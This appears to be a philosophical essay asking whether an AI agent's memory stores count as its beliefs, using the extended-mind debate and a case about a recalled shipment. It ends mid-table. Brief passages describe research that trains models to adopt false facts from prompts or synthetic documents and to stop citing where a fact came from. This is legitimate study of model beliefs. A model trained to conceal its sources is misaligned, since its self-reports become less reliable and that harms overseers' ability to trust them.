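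Otto's access to his notebook is worse than Inga's to her memory, but Clark and Chalmers don't think this matters much. Otto can't read the notebook in the shower, but Inga can't consult her memory while asleep either. The notebook is slow, but if Inga's friend Lucy had an unusually slow link to her own biological memory, we would still say she believed the museum was on 53rd Street, provided she didn't have to struggle to retrieve it. Otto has to read the entry, but the Terminator in the film also retrieves information by seeing it displayed in its field of vision, and it still seems to be remembering.

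Four features make Otto's case clear. The notebook is always with him, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant. He can get at the information easily. When he reads an entry, he automatically accepts it as true, without checking it as he would a stranger's claim. Finally, the entry is there because he consciously accepted it in the past. Clark and Chalmers are unsure about this last criterion, since people may pick up beliefs from subliminal perception. They set no sharp limit and think some intermediate cases may have no definite answer.

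### Four stores compared

Suppose the agent is the thread in which the coordinating instance talks to the wholesaler. The table applies the four criteria to four stores that this thread might use. It assumes an ordinary set-up, which a developer could change. Since nobody knows whether an instance consciously accepts anything, the last column shows only whether an earlier instance in the thread took the entry to be true when writing it.

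| Store | Constant presence | Easy access | Automatic endorsement | Past endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private notes file, written by this thread alone | Met if the software loads the file before each step; weaker if the instance must decide to open it | Met, since the file is usually short and its wording familiar | Usually met, because the notes read as the thread's own conclusions | Met for original notes; doubtful once software has merged or reworded them |
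| Notes file shared with subagents | Partly met, because a subagent can add a note after the thread last looked | Partly met, because a search can miss notes that others worded differently | Depends on instructions: an instance may take a subagent's note as settled or as a report to check | Met only for the thread's own entries |
| Company search index | Partly met: always available, but the instance searches only when a question seems to need it | Partly met, because results depend on the query and on the agent's permissions | Varies: an instance may accept today's stock list but question an old memo | Not met, because employees wrote the documents |
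| Open web | Not met for most tasks, which the agent finishes without it | Uneven: pages disappear, block automated readers or contradict each other | Should not be met, because anyone can publish a page, including someone trying to mislead the agent | Not met, because strangers wrote the pages |

A private notes file that the software loads every time is about as good a candidate as Otto's notebook. The web is a poor one. Clark and Chalmers thought it would probably fail several of their tests, except perhaps for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. An AI agent with a browser is reliant and skilled by design, so much of the case for excluding the web depends on the agent not trusting what it retrieves. Experiments are needed to find out whether models do distrust it. A gullible agent would endorse every page it opened, but it would be strange to count more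 of the web as part of its mind for that reason.

### Being connected to something and having it as a part

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object to the argument because being connected to a thing is not the same as having it as a part. Even a fast and reliable connection between Otto and the notebook may show only that the notebook feeds information into his thinking. Robert Rupert makes a similar point in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004). He notes that we need to know about the German economy of the 1920s to understand Nazi Germany's invasion of Poland, but that economy was not part of the invasion.

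This is not decisive, because Clark and Chalmers don't argue from connection alone. They also claim that the entry plays the role of a belief. Clark has since agreed that "coupling alone is not enough" (quoted in Sean Allen-Hermanson's *Superdupersizing the Mind*).

The further premise relies on functionalism, the view that a mental state's kind depends on what it does, not what it is made of (Wheeler 2010, *In Defense of Extended Functionalism*). In *Andy Clark on intrinsic content and extended cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accept, as a familiar point, that on many versions of functionalism a mind *could* extend beyond the skull. The dispute is about whether ordinary notebooks actually play the required role.

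Rupert prefers a more modest description of the same facts, called embedded cognition, in which thinking depends heavily on outside props but happens inside the organism. He argues that we should keep to this view unless the extended view explains more, because embedded cognition requires less revision of what we already think. Zhou and colleagues' comparison of an agent's external memory to a shopping list fits the embedded view because, as they point out, a list doesn't enlarge the shopper's biological memory.

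In variant 2, an assessor who agrees with Rupert will say that the coordinating instance could easily have found out about the recall. One who agrees with Clark and Chalmers may say that the agent already believed there was a recall. Both can predict the same behaviour, so watching the system for longer may not show who is right. They could still disagree about whether the agent contradicted its own beliefs when it approved the sale.

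### How far the mind would spread

If Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind, it is hard to say what else does. Rupert points out that anyone with a telephone can call directory assistance. The operator is always available and easy to reach, and Otto believes whatever the operator tells him about phone numbers. By the first three criteria, Otto has a true belief about the number of every person listed, which is absurd. An agent's search index raises the same problem. Connecting an agent to a million company documents surely doesn't make it believe everything in them before it has read any.

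The fourth criterion would solve this problem, because Otto never accepted all those phone numbers. Rupert objects to this solution because Otto's acceptance takes place inside his head. That gives the head a special status, which Clark and Chalmers had set out to deny. And if a note needs Otto's inner approval to become his belief, it seems more natural to say that Otto uses the notebook than that it is part of him.

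Clark later tried to limit what counts as part of the mind by considering what a resource is for. Allen-Hermanson reports that Clark considered whether rain beating on a window is part of a writer's mind if it helps to pace the writer's thoughts. Clark thinks it isn't, because the rain doesn't belong to any system selected or maintained to support thinking. In Clark's view, a speaker's gestures can be part of the mind because they belong to such a system and feed back into the thinking that produced them. Allen-Hermanson replies that such feedback is too common to help determine what is part of the mind. A poker player who loses money may play worse as a result and lose still more, but nobody thinks the lost money is part of the player's mind.

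A store's purpose is easier to establish for software than for people, because we can ask the developer. A developer who adds a notes file presumably means it to serve as the agent's memory, whereas people put pages on the web for many reasons. But a store's purpose can't replace the agent's own use and endorsement of what it contains. A company might build a search index specifically for its agents, and that wouldn't make the agents believe every document in it.

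### Whether notes behave like memories

Rupert's other main argument comes from experiments on human memory. People first learn a list of married couples, including John and Sally. They are then told that the couples have all remarried and that John is now with Mary. They learn the new pairs more slowly than they would learn a list of new names, an effect psychologists call negative transfer. Someone who writes both lists down doesn't have this problem. People also remember a pair of words better if they make up their own sentence to connect them than if they read someone else's, but a notebook entry is equally easy to look up whoever composed it. Rupert concludes that notebooks and memories are different kinds of thing. He doubts that defining a broader kind that covers both, "generic memory", would explain anything.

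Clark's reply, which Wadham sets out in *Common-Sense Functionalism and the Extended Mind*, is to imagine a Martian whose memory has none of these quirks but who is otherwise psychologically like us. We would say that the Martian's memory is a little different from ours, and it would be chauvinistic to say that the Martian has no memory. If a Martian can remember without the quirks, they aren't essential to memory, and Otto's notebook doesn't need them. We can defend a language model's memory store in the same way.

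The philosopher Mark Sprevak applies Clark's method to Clark's own criteria. If a feature is inessential whenever we can imagine a creature that lacks it and still remembers, then the criteria are inessential too. We can imagine a creature that often forgets to consult its memory, or one that double-checks each memory before relying on it, and both still seem to have memories. Without the criteria, nothing rules out counting the phone directory as part of someone's memory. Sprevak's examples, some of which appear in the blog post *The evolutionary implausability of outlandish alien cognition* (2013), include an alien that stores its memories internally as ink marks. If those ink marks can be memories, a functionalist has no obvious reason to deny that ink marks in a book can be, and even an unread dictionary on someone's desk might then be part of their mind. Sprevak finds this so implausible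 that he counts it against functionalism itself. A functionalist could exclude the dictionary by making the required role more demanding, but that would probably exclude Otto's notebook too.

Wadham thinks Clark and Sprevak both wrongly assume that a missing feature matters only if it is necessary on its own. A car without doors is still a car, and so is a car without an engine or without wheels, but it doesn't follow that something with none of these is a car. Similarly, a store might still count as memory if it lacked any one of memory's features, but not if it lacked most of them at once.

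Nicholas Shea's *Functionalist Interrelations among Human Psychological States Inter Se, Ditto for Martians* excludes the dictionary in another way, by separating what makes something a mental state at all from what makes it a belief in particular. To be a human belief, a state may have to be related in certain ways to a human's other mental states. The alien's ink marks may be suitably related to its other states, but the marks in a human's notebook are not suitably related to anyone's.

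Daniel Weiskopf describes one such relation in *Patrolling the mind's boundaries*. Our beliefs change together. If I learn that the museum has closed for good, I stop believing that its café makes a good latte, usually without thinking about it. Weiskopf imagines Waldo, who keeps some information in a notebook and some in his head. Waldo writes down the museum's address, later hears that the museum has been demolished, and remembers this without writing it down. His notebook still gives the address. Otto may even have written on page 10 of his notebook that the museum is on 53rd Street and on page 20 that it no longer exists. If these entries are beliefs, Otto believes two things that obviously can't both be true. A larger notebook is more useful but makes such contradictions more likely.

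Weiskopf claims only that beliefs normally respond to relevant new information, which allows for the fact that people can also be inconsistent and stubborn. The updating doesn't have to work as it does in a brain. Waldo could go through the whole notebook every time he learned something, though few people do. In Weiskopf's example of an external memory that would qualify, an electronic device is connected to the brain of a woman called Wanda and updates along with the rest of her memory.

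Weiskopf's objection is the most useful of these to an assessor, because an assessor can test for updating. Suppose the maker withdraws the recall of lot 7 and a subagent files a note saying so. If the store only accumulates text, the old note stays unchanged, and a later search might return either note. A store whose software reliably resolved such conflicts would be closer to Wanda's device than to Otto's notebook.

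### When the agent is a language model

Clark and Chalmers had to argue that it doesn't matter that Otto reads his notebook while Inga remembers without reading anything. This contrast is much weaker for a language model, which reads both retrieved notes and its own recent words as text in its context. For example, an instance that writes out a plan and then follows it is relying on text it wrote. So having to read a note doesn't distinguish the note from the instance's own earlier reasoning. They still differ in how they reach the context, since the note must be found by a successful search and the instance's recent words are already there.

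van Duijn and colleagues suggest a different comparison. They liken the context to working memory, which holds what a person is using at the moment, and they place long-term knowledge in the weights. External storage is then the notebook. On this picture the weights are the proper counterpart of Inga's memory. A model can name the capital of France when nothing in its context mentions it. The weights are always present and need no search query, and what they contribute usually comes out in an answer with no separate stage at which the model could check it. They don't meet the fourth criterion, because the model never accepted its training data in the way that Otto accepted the museum's address. If we nevertheless think that models have beliefs in their weights, we have another reason to doubt that criterion.

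More surprisingly, Weiskopf's test may also exclude a language model's weights. An instance told that the museum has gone will probably stop recommending the café for the rest of the conversation. But its weights stay the same, so another instance may send the next visitor there. If failing to update disqualifies Otto's notebook, it should disqualify the weights too, and then the model has no standing beliefs, only those it forms within a context. Anyone who finds this too severe could instead test whether the whole system, after learning of the demolition, goes on to act on that information, whichever part stores it. An agent with a well-kept notes file might pass this test though the bare model fails.

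An instance's memory file would count as part of the agent only if the instance used it. Mainen (2026), in *The Library Theorem*, argues that a model with an indexed file system is a different cognitive system from the model alone, because the files do the job that a larger context would do. But this holds only as long as the model consults the files. A model that skips the index and answers from what it learned in training is reasoning from its weights, with all their limitations. For example, an instance would be doing this if it approved lot 7 because it had learned in training that the maker's products were reliable, however good the recall notes in the file were.

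### Whether speed decides it

If a store counts as an agent's memory only when the agent consults it regularly, the time each lookup takes may matter. Khan and Lipizzi (2026) base a criterion on lookup time in *Memory in the Loop*. They distinguish a *turn*, one exchange with the user or the environment, from a *step*, one call to the model within a turn. Many systems query their store at most once a turn because a query over a network is slow. A cloud database takes about 110 milliseconds to answer, while a store running in the same process as the agent takes about 0.1 milliseconds. For twenty lookups in a turn, they measured 1.7 milliseconds with an in-process store and estimated 2.2 seconds with a cloud database.

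They calculate how many lookups an agent can afford at each step. Let β be the largest share of the total time that memory may take up, r the time for a step of reasoning, and c the time for one lookup. Then

f_max = (β / (1 − β)) × (r / c).

With β = 0.1 and r = 1 second, the agent can make about 953 lookups per step with the fast store but only 0.36 with the cloud database. These figures include embedding, which turns a query into a list of numbers so that the software can search by meaning. If the agent sends its queries over a network for embedding, it can make only 0.55 lookups per step even with the fast store.

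Khan and Lipizzi read Clark and Chalmers's first two criteria, constant presence and easy access, largely as a limit on this delay. A store is eligible to be working memory if using it takes little time compared with a step of reasoning. An eligible store becomes working memory if the developer has set up the agent to consult it and act on the result. Their threshold depends on how fast the agent thinks, so a store that takes 110 milliseconds to consult could be working memory for a slow enough thinker. By that measure, Otto's notebook, which takes seconds to consult, is long-term memory.

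Khan and Lipizzi's main experiment tests whether the speed of memory lookups affects how well an agent performs. Two small GPT-5 models each sorted 24 security alerts over four turns. Half of the alerts were reworded duplicates, and the models could see only their last four exchanges. Each time a model decided to investigate an alert, code searched the store for an earlier investigation of the same incident and blocked the new one if it found a match. Lookups could take at most 100 milliseconds per turn, after which the model's decisions went through unchecked. Khan and Lipizzi varied only the delay added to the lookups, and ran five sets of alerts for each model.

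| Delay added to each lookup | Repeated investigations, out of 12 duplicates (averages for the two models) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0 |
| 5 ms | 0.0 |
| 15 ms | 1.4 and 1.6 |
| 30 ms | 4.4 and 4.0 |
| 50 ms | 6.2 and 6.2 |
| 110 ms | 7.2 and 7.2 |

The difference between no delay and 110 milliseconds had the lowest p-value that five sets of alerts could produce (p = 0.0079). Khan developed the store used in the experiment, but every row used the same store, so this shouldn't have affected the comparison.

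In another experiment, a user planning a trip mentioned five requirements early on and asked for all of them at the end of six turns. The agent could see only the last four messages. Without a store, four GPT-5 models, with five runs each, recalled none of the requirements, even when told that they would no longer see earlier messages. With a fast store, the models' averages ranged from 3.6 to 4.8 out of five. The store kept everything the models saved, but they often saved the same requirement several times in different words, then searched only once, for eight items, so duplicates crowded some requirements out of the results. When Khan and Lipizzi added a check that silently skipped duplicates, the averages rose to between 4.8 and 5.0.

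Models with no store scored five out of five in all twenty runs when told to repeat every requirement at the end of each reply. Their earlier replies served as their memory. This worked just as well over 25 turns, but it used more tokens than the store with the duplicate check because the models wrote out the whole list every time.

Speed mattered in these results only because a slow store went unconsulted under a tight time limit, so they don't show that speed itself makes a store eligible to be part of the agent. Every lookup returned the right answer, however long the delay. When Khan and Lipizzi raised the limit to 500 milliseconds per turn, one of the models, with a delay of 110 milliseconds, averaged only 1.6 repeated investigations. When they put the store's contents into the context at the start of each turn, the two models averaged 0.6 and 0.4, which was not significantly worse than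 with the fast store. Speed makes frequent consultation practical, but only the consultation counts towards the first criterion. In the trip experiment, the store was extremely fast but went almost unread, and Khan and Lipizzi don't claim that it was working memory.

Lucy's case counts against any stronger claim about speed. If her slow link to her memory doesn't stop her from believing that the museum is on 53rd Street, a slow database shouldn't rule out standing beliefs either. This is consistent with Khan and Lipizzi's threshold, which concerns working memory. But the notes about lot 7 would be standing beliefs if they were beliefs at all, so the threshold has little bearing on them.

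The security experiment also leaves it unclear whose memory the store would be. The models recognised only about five of the twelve duplicates by themselves, and the code stopped the rest after a model had already decided to investigate. In those cases the store affected what the arrangement did, but the instance had not remembered the earlier alert, so if the store was part of any memory, it was the arrangement's.

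### The unread notes about lot 7

In variant 2, the assessor should first find out how the system normally uses its shared memory. If the coordinating instance checks it only at the start of a task, notes that a subagent writes later fail the first criterion. Calling them the agent's beliefs would be like crediting Otto with the contents of a notebook that he opens only at the start of each day. Khan and Lipizzi suggest a rule of thumb for designers that would have helped here: lookups are too far apart if a mistake can arise between them.

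If the software normally checks the store before every answer, and a network fault prevented it this once, the case is more like Inga failing to recall something she knows. People often fail to think of something they know when they need it, as Rupert notes, and we don't conclude that they never believed it. If the agent also normally endorses its subagents' notes, and old notes change when the facts do, the assessor has some grounds for saying that the arrangement had standing beliefs that the maker had recalled lot 7 and that the shipment came from lot 7. Even so, the coordinating instance believed neither when it answered the user, and there was no note that the firm must not sell the shipment.

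## Measuring whether stored information governs what the agent does

Whether the unread notes about lot 7 were beliefs depends on what the system normally does with such notes. An assessor can find this out by running the system many times and counting. Five measurements cover most of what matters:

1. Access: how often the relevant entry reaches an instance's context when the task calls for it.
2. Use: how often the instance acts on the entry once it is there.
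3. Generality: whether access and use stay the same when the user words the task differently.
4. Robustness: whether the instance still acts on the entry when it contradicts what the model learned in training.
5. Revision: whether related entries change when someone corrects one.

The access and use measures quantify Clark and Chalmers's criteria of availability and endorsement. The revision measure quantifies how much stored information changes together, as Weiskopf's objection says beliefs do.

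### Changing the store instead of asking the agent

If an agent is asked whether the maker has recalled lot 7, its answer is good evidence of what it believes now but poor evidence of what it believed when it approved the sale. The question may prompt the search that the agent failed to make earlier. An instance that approved the sale without opening the store can find the note once someone mentions a recall, and then answer correctly.

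Agents also volunteer little about what they relied on. Pandey (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, gave three open-weight models a note of the user's preferences that contradicted a file of the developer's procedures, for example by naming a different server. In 89% of 1,383 runs, the agent didn't mention the contradiction. Where the conflict was about facts or methods, agents followed the procedures more often when they were moved closer to the task, an effect that an agent is unlikely to mention when it explains its reasons.

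Training can make self-reports even less reliable. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a small model to treat any fact in a marked part of its prompt as true, then rewarded it for using the fact without saying where it came from. The model cited the prompt less often, but they warn that this reward directly optimized the model for their main measure of belief, which made high scores harder to trust.

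A more informative test is to change the store, keep everything else the same and see whether the behaviour changes. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) defines a memory's value by its effect on the answer when the software forces it into the context. Adding a note shows whether it can affect behaviour. Deleting it shows whether the behaviour depended on having it. Editing it, such as by changing "lot 7" to "lot 8", shows whether the agent responds to the note's content.

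Deletion alone can mislead an assessor about whether an agent uses the content of its stored information. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four systems whose agents learn from stored experience, using 13 models and 9 environments. The stored experience included raw records of earlier attempts and short summaries of the lessons. On most tasks, agents did much worse when the researchers removed the raw records or replaced them with irrelevant ones. In one system that stored only summaries, deleting them lowered the agent's success rate, but performance hardly changed when the researchers replaced them with meaningless symbols. The agent seems to have benefited from having some text in that position, regardless of its content. An assessor who only deleted the summaries would have credited the agent with believing the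 lessons.

*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports a much clearer dependence on memory in robot agents. Swapping in different facts changed all 401 of their decisions. In a related test, shuffling the records cut the share of correct decisions from 100% to 51.5%, close to the 53% the agents achieved with no memory. The content of these records governed the decisions, although the experiment didn't test whether a working system would have written or retrieved them.

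The assessor also needs trials without the note. According to *From Evidence to Action* (2026), agents that use tools may take an action even when experimenters withhold the decisive evidence for it. If an agent would have acted the same way without the note, we can't use its action to judge whether it believed the note.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. An assessor puts the recall note in the wholesaler's shared memory and asks 200 times whether the firm may sell the shipment. The agent withholds it in 138 trials. The assessor then deletes the note and repeats the test, and the agent withholds it in only 10 of 200 trials. The note raised the rate of withholding from 5% to 69%, so the agent's behaviour depends on the note.

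The logs show that the search missed the note in most of the other 31% of trials. It returned the note in 150 of the 200 trials, and the coordinating instance followed it in 135 of those, or 90%. In the 50 trials where the search missed the note, the agent withheld the shipment three times, about as often as when there was no note.

Next the assessor rewords the task. The user now asks for a list of Thursday's deliveries, which should leave out any recalled goods.

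| | Original wording | Reworded tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Search returned the note | 150 of 200 (75%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Agent followed the note when the search returned it | 135 of 150 (90%) | 54 of 60 (90%) |
| Agent withheld the shipment when the search missed the note | 3 of 50 (6%) | 6 of 140 (4%) |
| Agent withheld the shipment overall | 138 of 200 (69%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |

Let r be the rate of access, u the rate of use, and b the rate at which the agent withholds the shipment without the note. The overall rate W is then

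W = r × u + (1 − r) × b.

With u fixed at 0.9 and b at 0.05, this gives about 0.69 for the original wording (r = 0.75) and about 0.31 for the reworded tasks (r = 0.30). Both figures are close to what the assessor counted, and the difference between them comes entirely from r.

Instructing the model more firmly to trust its memory would achieve very little, though someone who saw only the overall rates might try it, thinking the model had begun to doubt the note. Even if the instance followed the note every time it had access to it, the agent would withhold the shipment in only about 34% of the reworded trials. Restoring access to 75% of trials would bring the rate back to 69%.

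How strongly the result supports attributing a belief depends on whether we mean a single instance or the whole arrangement. An instance that has the note acts as though the maker has recalled lot 7, however the user words the task, so we have good grounds for saying that it believes this. An instance without the note acts as though no note existed. The case for attributing the belief to the whole arrangement is reasonable on the original wording but weak on the reworded tasks, where the information affects fewer than a third of the outcomes.

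The assessor should also check for sampling error and selection effects. Sixty trials are few enough that a true rate of use anywhere from about 80% to 95% would fit the data. The trials in which the search succeeded may also have been unusual, perhaps because the instance was already looking for safety problems when it wrote its query. Placing the note in the context in every trial would show how often the instance follows it regardless of the search. In the shipment case, the agent fails to access the stored information in variant 2 and fails to use it in variant 3.

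### Access and use in real memory systems

Real systems can show the same pattern. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini on 1,540 questions about long conversations, combining three ways of storing the conversations with three ways of searching them. Depending on the combination, the model failed on 11% to 46% of all questions because the necessary information never reached the context, and on only 4% to 8% when a relevant entry was there. The paper's figures imply that, in all nine combinations, the model correctly answered 88% to 93% of the questions that were not retrieval failures.

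Yuan and colleagues count a retrieval failure even if the store never contained the detail, so some of these failures began when the system wrote the entry. With the best search method, the model answered 81% of questions correctly from raw pieces of conversation, 77% from a list of extracted facts and 73% from one-paragraph summaries.

Agents do not always use stored information this reliably. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests 400 cases in which a later remark implies that an earlier memory is out of date. For example, a user who cycles to work mentions having broken a leg. For each case, the researchers asked directly whether the old fact still held, made a request that took it for granted (a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day), and made an ordinary request that depended on the change (a plan for this week's commute).

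The best model without a memory system was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the whole conversation in its context. When both remarks concerned the same subject, it succeeded on 92% of the direct questions, 71% of the ordinary requests and 30% of the requests that assumed the old fact was still true. When the change affected the old fact only indirectly, as with the broken leg, the rates were 69%, 55% and 14%. An assessor who asked only direct questions would greatly overestimate how much the new information governed the model's behaviour.

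Chao and colleagues also examined LightMem, a memory system running on the older model GPT-4o-mini. For the direct questions, LightMem retrieved the new remark in 77.5% of cases, but 56% of its answers in those cases were still wrong. For requests that took the old fact for granted, it failed in 99% of the cases where it had retrieved the new remark. These results differ from those of Yuan and colleagues partly because the tasks were different. The model in Yuan and colleagues' study mostly needed an entry that contained the answer, while LightMem usually retrieved the old and new remarks together and had to work out that the new one cancelled the old.

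*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) shows most clearly how much harm an old entry does. It uses 892 real facts that changed over time, such as which team a cyclist rides for. On the 468 facts kept for the final test, an ordinary similarity search ranked an outdated version first 53% of the time. Murshed then compared two memory systems that returned the same statement first for every question. One had overwritten the older versions, and the other left them further down the list. Qwen2.5 14B answered 98% of questions correctly with the first system and 33% with the second, while GLM-4.6 answered 98% and 68% correctly. Showing the model the date of each statement removed nearly all of the difference.

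An assessor should record everything a search returns. If the only note in the agent's context is a clear one that lot 7 has been recalled, the test may greatly overestimate how often the agent would use that note when the store also contains last month's note that lot 7 is fine.

### When the note contradicts the model's training

A model can also have a note in its context and still follow what it learned in training. Early estimates of how often this happens seemed to conflict. Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models kept their trained answers about 47% of the time, whereas Xie and colleagues later found that models adopted the text's answer about 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) attributes the difference to the texts. Longpre's team had swapped a name in an existing passage, which left clues that something was wrong, while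 Xie's team used fluent passages that supported the new answer.

Jeripity Venkata asked five models 450 factual questions, such as who directed a certain film, and supplied a sentence containing a wrong answer with each question. The table shows how often each model adopted that answer. The last column comes from a smaller test with 100 questions.

| Model | Sentence shown with the question | Sentence shown after the model gave its own answer | Model told to use its own knowledge |
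|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

When told to use only the document, all five adopted the wrong answer every time. Well-known facts were harder to override. Once Claude Sonnet 4.6 had given its own answer, it switched for 95% of the most obscure facts and 72% of the best-known ones.

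An instruction to ignore a text works less well when the text is persuasive. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) gave GPT-5.2 whole passages and told it to answer from its own knowledge. It scored 89% when the passage agreed with what it had learned, 34% when the passage made a plausible case for another answer, and 72% when the passage was implausible.

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, mainly on false statements about capital cities. Rewording the question could change how often a model gave its trained answer by 80 percentage points or more. For one older model, inserting a passage about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers that followed the statement from 29% to 93%. In several newer models, the same kind of filler lowered that share. Because robustness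 varies with the prompt, an assessor has to measure it with the prompts that the system really uses.

The weights probably contain nothing about lot 7 itself, but they may contain a general expectation that this maker's goods are safe, which can lead the agent to discount evidence. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), AI agents analysed biological data that the researchers had altered to support the opposite conclusion. The agents followed the altered data in 58% of runs. When the researchers hid the gene names, so the agents could not rely on what they had learned about those genes, the figure rose to 93%. Our assessor could similarly replace the maker's name with a code. If the agent then follows the recall note more often, the maker's reputation was probably leading it to discount the note.

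Recalls also change over time, which may make them harder to learn from a note. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that retrieved text persuades models least about facts that are disputed or change over time. A memory store is most useful for facts that change.

A model can act on a text without firmly believing it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used 24 false facts to compare ways of changing what Llama 3.3 70B believes. When they put a false fact in the prompt, the model used it to write code or make estimates, but often abandoned it when told to scrutinise its beliefs or when another model argued against it. The model's internal states for these facts also differed from those for facts it had learned in the ordinary way. When they instead trained the model on thousands of documents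 that assumed the fact was true, its belief usually survived these challenges, except where the fact contradicted basic knowledge of the world.

This suggests that a retrieved note may produce a rather shallow belief, but the facts in these experiments were false, and a reasonable believer would give up a false belief when given a good argument against it. A fairer test would challenge the recall note with a bad reason, such as a salesman's assurance that the lot looks fine, and separately with a good one, such as a notice from the maker withdrawing the recall. Only the notice should change a sensible believer's mind. The assessor should not count it against the agent if it cites the note, since people who say they read about a recall in a notice usually believe in the recall. Sutradhar and Roger do count citing the prompt as a failure to believe, but their aim was to make a supplied fact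 indistinguishable from the model's own knowledge.

### Correcting a belief that is stored in several places

Theories of belief revision usually start with a single set of beliefs and describe which to give up when new information contradicts them. An agent may have no such set. Suppose the maker withdraws the recall of lot 7. The original recall note is in shared memory, a weekly summary lists the lot as unsafe, a delivery plan leaves it out, and an instance that read the note an hour ago still has it in its context. Correcting the note doesn't change the summary, the plan or that instance's context, and nothing written to shared memory changes the model's weights.

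The software may fail to correct even the note. When new remarks arrived in LightMem, it found the corresponding old entry among its three closest matches in 60.5% of cases, but flagged only 3.3% of those entries for updating. Murshed tested other systems on 150 facts and found a different failure in each. Graphiti correctly marked 157 of 179 outdated entries as invalid, but its standard search ignored the marks, so the current version came first only 35% of the time. When Murshed changed the search to use the marks, this rose to 83%. In one version of Mem0, an update could give an entry a new label but leave the old text in place. Murshed also rebuilt ERASE, a published method that edits or deletes old entries when a new one arrives. When the smaller of two models made the decisions, ERASE deleted some facts unrelated to the new entry.

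Entries that depend on the corrected one are harder to find. *PACMI* (2026) describes a 100-case benchmark for this problem. In each case, one memory supports a second, and the agent has used the second in a third. New evidence then overturns the first memory, and the system should revise the memories that depend on it without discarding a similar one that is still valid. For lot 7, the chain might run from the recall notice to the summary to the delivery plan.

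One remedy is to check for outdated entries when new information arrives, instead of leaving this to whichever instance searches the memory store next. Chao and colleagues built a prototype that finds older entries the new information might affect, marks each as current, outdated or uncertain, and lets the model rely only on the current ones. With GPT-4o-mini, it raised overall accuracy on their test from 9% to 68%. It did far better on direct questions (about 90%) than on ordinary requests (32% to 43%), so keeping the store up to date doesn't guarantee that the agent will act on it. *MoM* (2026) similarly reports fewer outdated answers from a memory that records where each entry came from and whether it still holds. Labeling outdated entries instead of deleting them also preserves a record, which the wholesaler may later need to show what the store contained on the day of the sale.

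To measure revision, the assessor can file the withdrawal notice, wait for the software to finish its usual updates, and then check the note, the summary, the plan and the behaviour of any instance still running. If only some of these have changed, it may be impossible to say what the arrangement as a whole believes about lot 7. We can still say what each instance believes, because each acts on what is in its own context.

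### Believing something when asked in a certain way

A yes-or-no attribution works well when the measurements agree. If access and use are both near 100% across many kinds of task, and corrections spread to related entries, we can say that the agent believes the maker has recalled lot 7. A yes or no also suits questions about a single reply from one instance.

When the measurements disagree, a plain "it believes this" or "it doesn't" will lead to bad predictions. One of the models that Slocum and colleagues trained used a false law of gravity to solve physics problems, but recognised the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Either answer would predict only one of these behaviours. It is more accurate to say that the model believes the law when solving problems but not when criticising texts. Similarly, the arrangement in the worked example mostly acts on the recall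 when the user asks whether the firm may sell the shipment, but mostly doesn't when the user asks for a delivery list.

One objection to graded belief is that it confuses a belief with a success rate. In each reworded trial, an instance either had the note or didn't, and nothing in the system had 30% of a belief. People, too, sometimes fail to recall what they believe. The objection seems right about instances, so the assessor should report access and use separately. It is less convincing about a thread or an arrangement that lasts through all the trials, because that is a single thing that acts on the information in some situations and not in others.

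The critic may add that philosophers already use degrees of belief to describe how confident someone is. An agent that always retrieves a note saying "possible recall" might withhold the shipment 69% of the time because it is unsure. An agent that retrieves a definite recall notice three times in four might also withhold it 69% of the time without being unsure at all. Saying only that the agent "believes it to degree 0.69" would hide this difference, so it is better to name the condition than to give a single number.

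Conditions can also make an attribution too easy to defend. "It believes this when asked in exactly these words" is hard to refute, but predicts almost nothing and so lacks what Lederman and Mahowald call power. The assessor should state the condition before running further tests and choose one that covers untried tasks, such as any request that mentions selling or safety. If the agent acts on the recall in those tasks, the qualified attribution has predicted something that an unqualified "yes" or "no" would not have.

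## Deciding whether another instance's information counts

In variant 1 of the shipment case there is no store to test, because subagent A did not share the recall of lot 7 and subagent B did not share the shipment's lot number. If the coordinating instance knew these facts when it approved the sale, it was only because other instances knew them. Similarly, we sometimes say that a firm knew about a fault because one of its engineers did, or that a man knows when his dentist's appointment is because his wife keeps the diary. Whether this is more than a figure of speech depends on how the engineer is connected to the rest of the firm, or the wife to her husband.

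### What a group knows

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) gives an exact definition of what a processor knows in a network where processors communicate by sending messages. What a processor knows depends only on its local history, which consists of the information it started with and the events it has observed since. A *possible world* is a complete way that things might be, and a processor knows a fact if the fact is true in every world that its history leaves open. Halpern and Moses later wrote a textbook on the subject, *Reasoning About Knowledge*, with Ronald Fagin and Moshe Vardi.

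For a group, the definitions are:

- *Individual knowledge*: a member knows a fact if it is true in every world open to that member.
- *Everyone's knowledge*: every member knows the fact, so it is true in every world open to at least one of them.
- *Distributed knowledge*: the fact is true in every world open to all the members at once. Someone who knew everything that each member knows would know it.
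- *Common knowledge*: everyone knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

In the shipment case, suppose that only two things are uncertain, which gives four worlds.

| World | Maker has recalled lot 7 | Shipment comes from lot 7 | Open to A | Open to B | Open to coordinating instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
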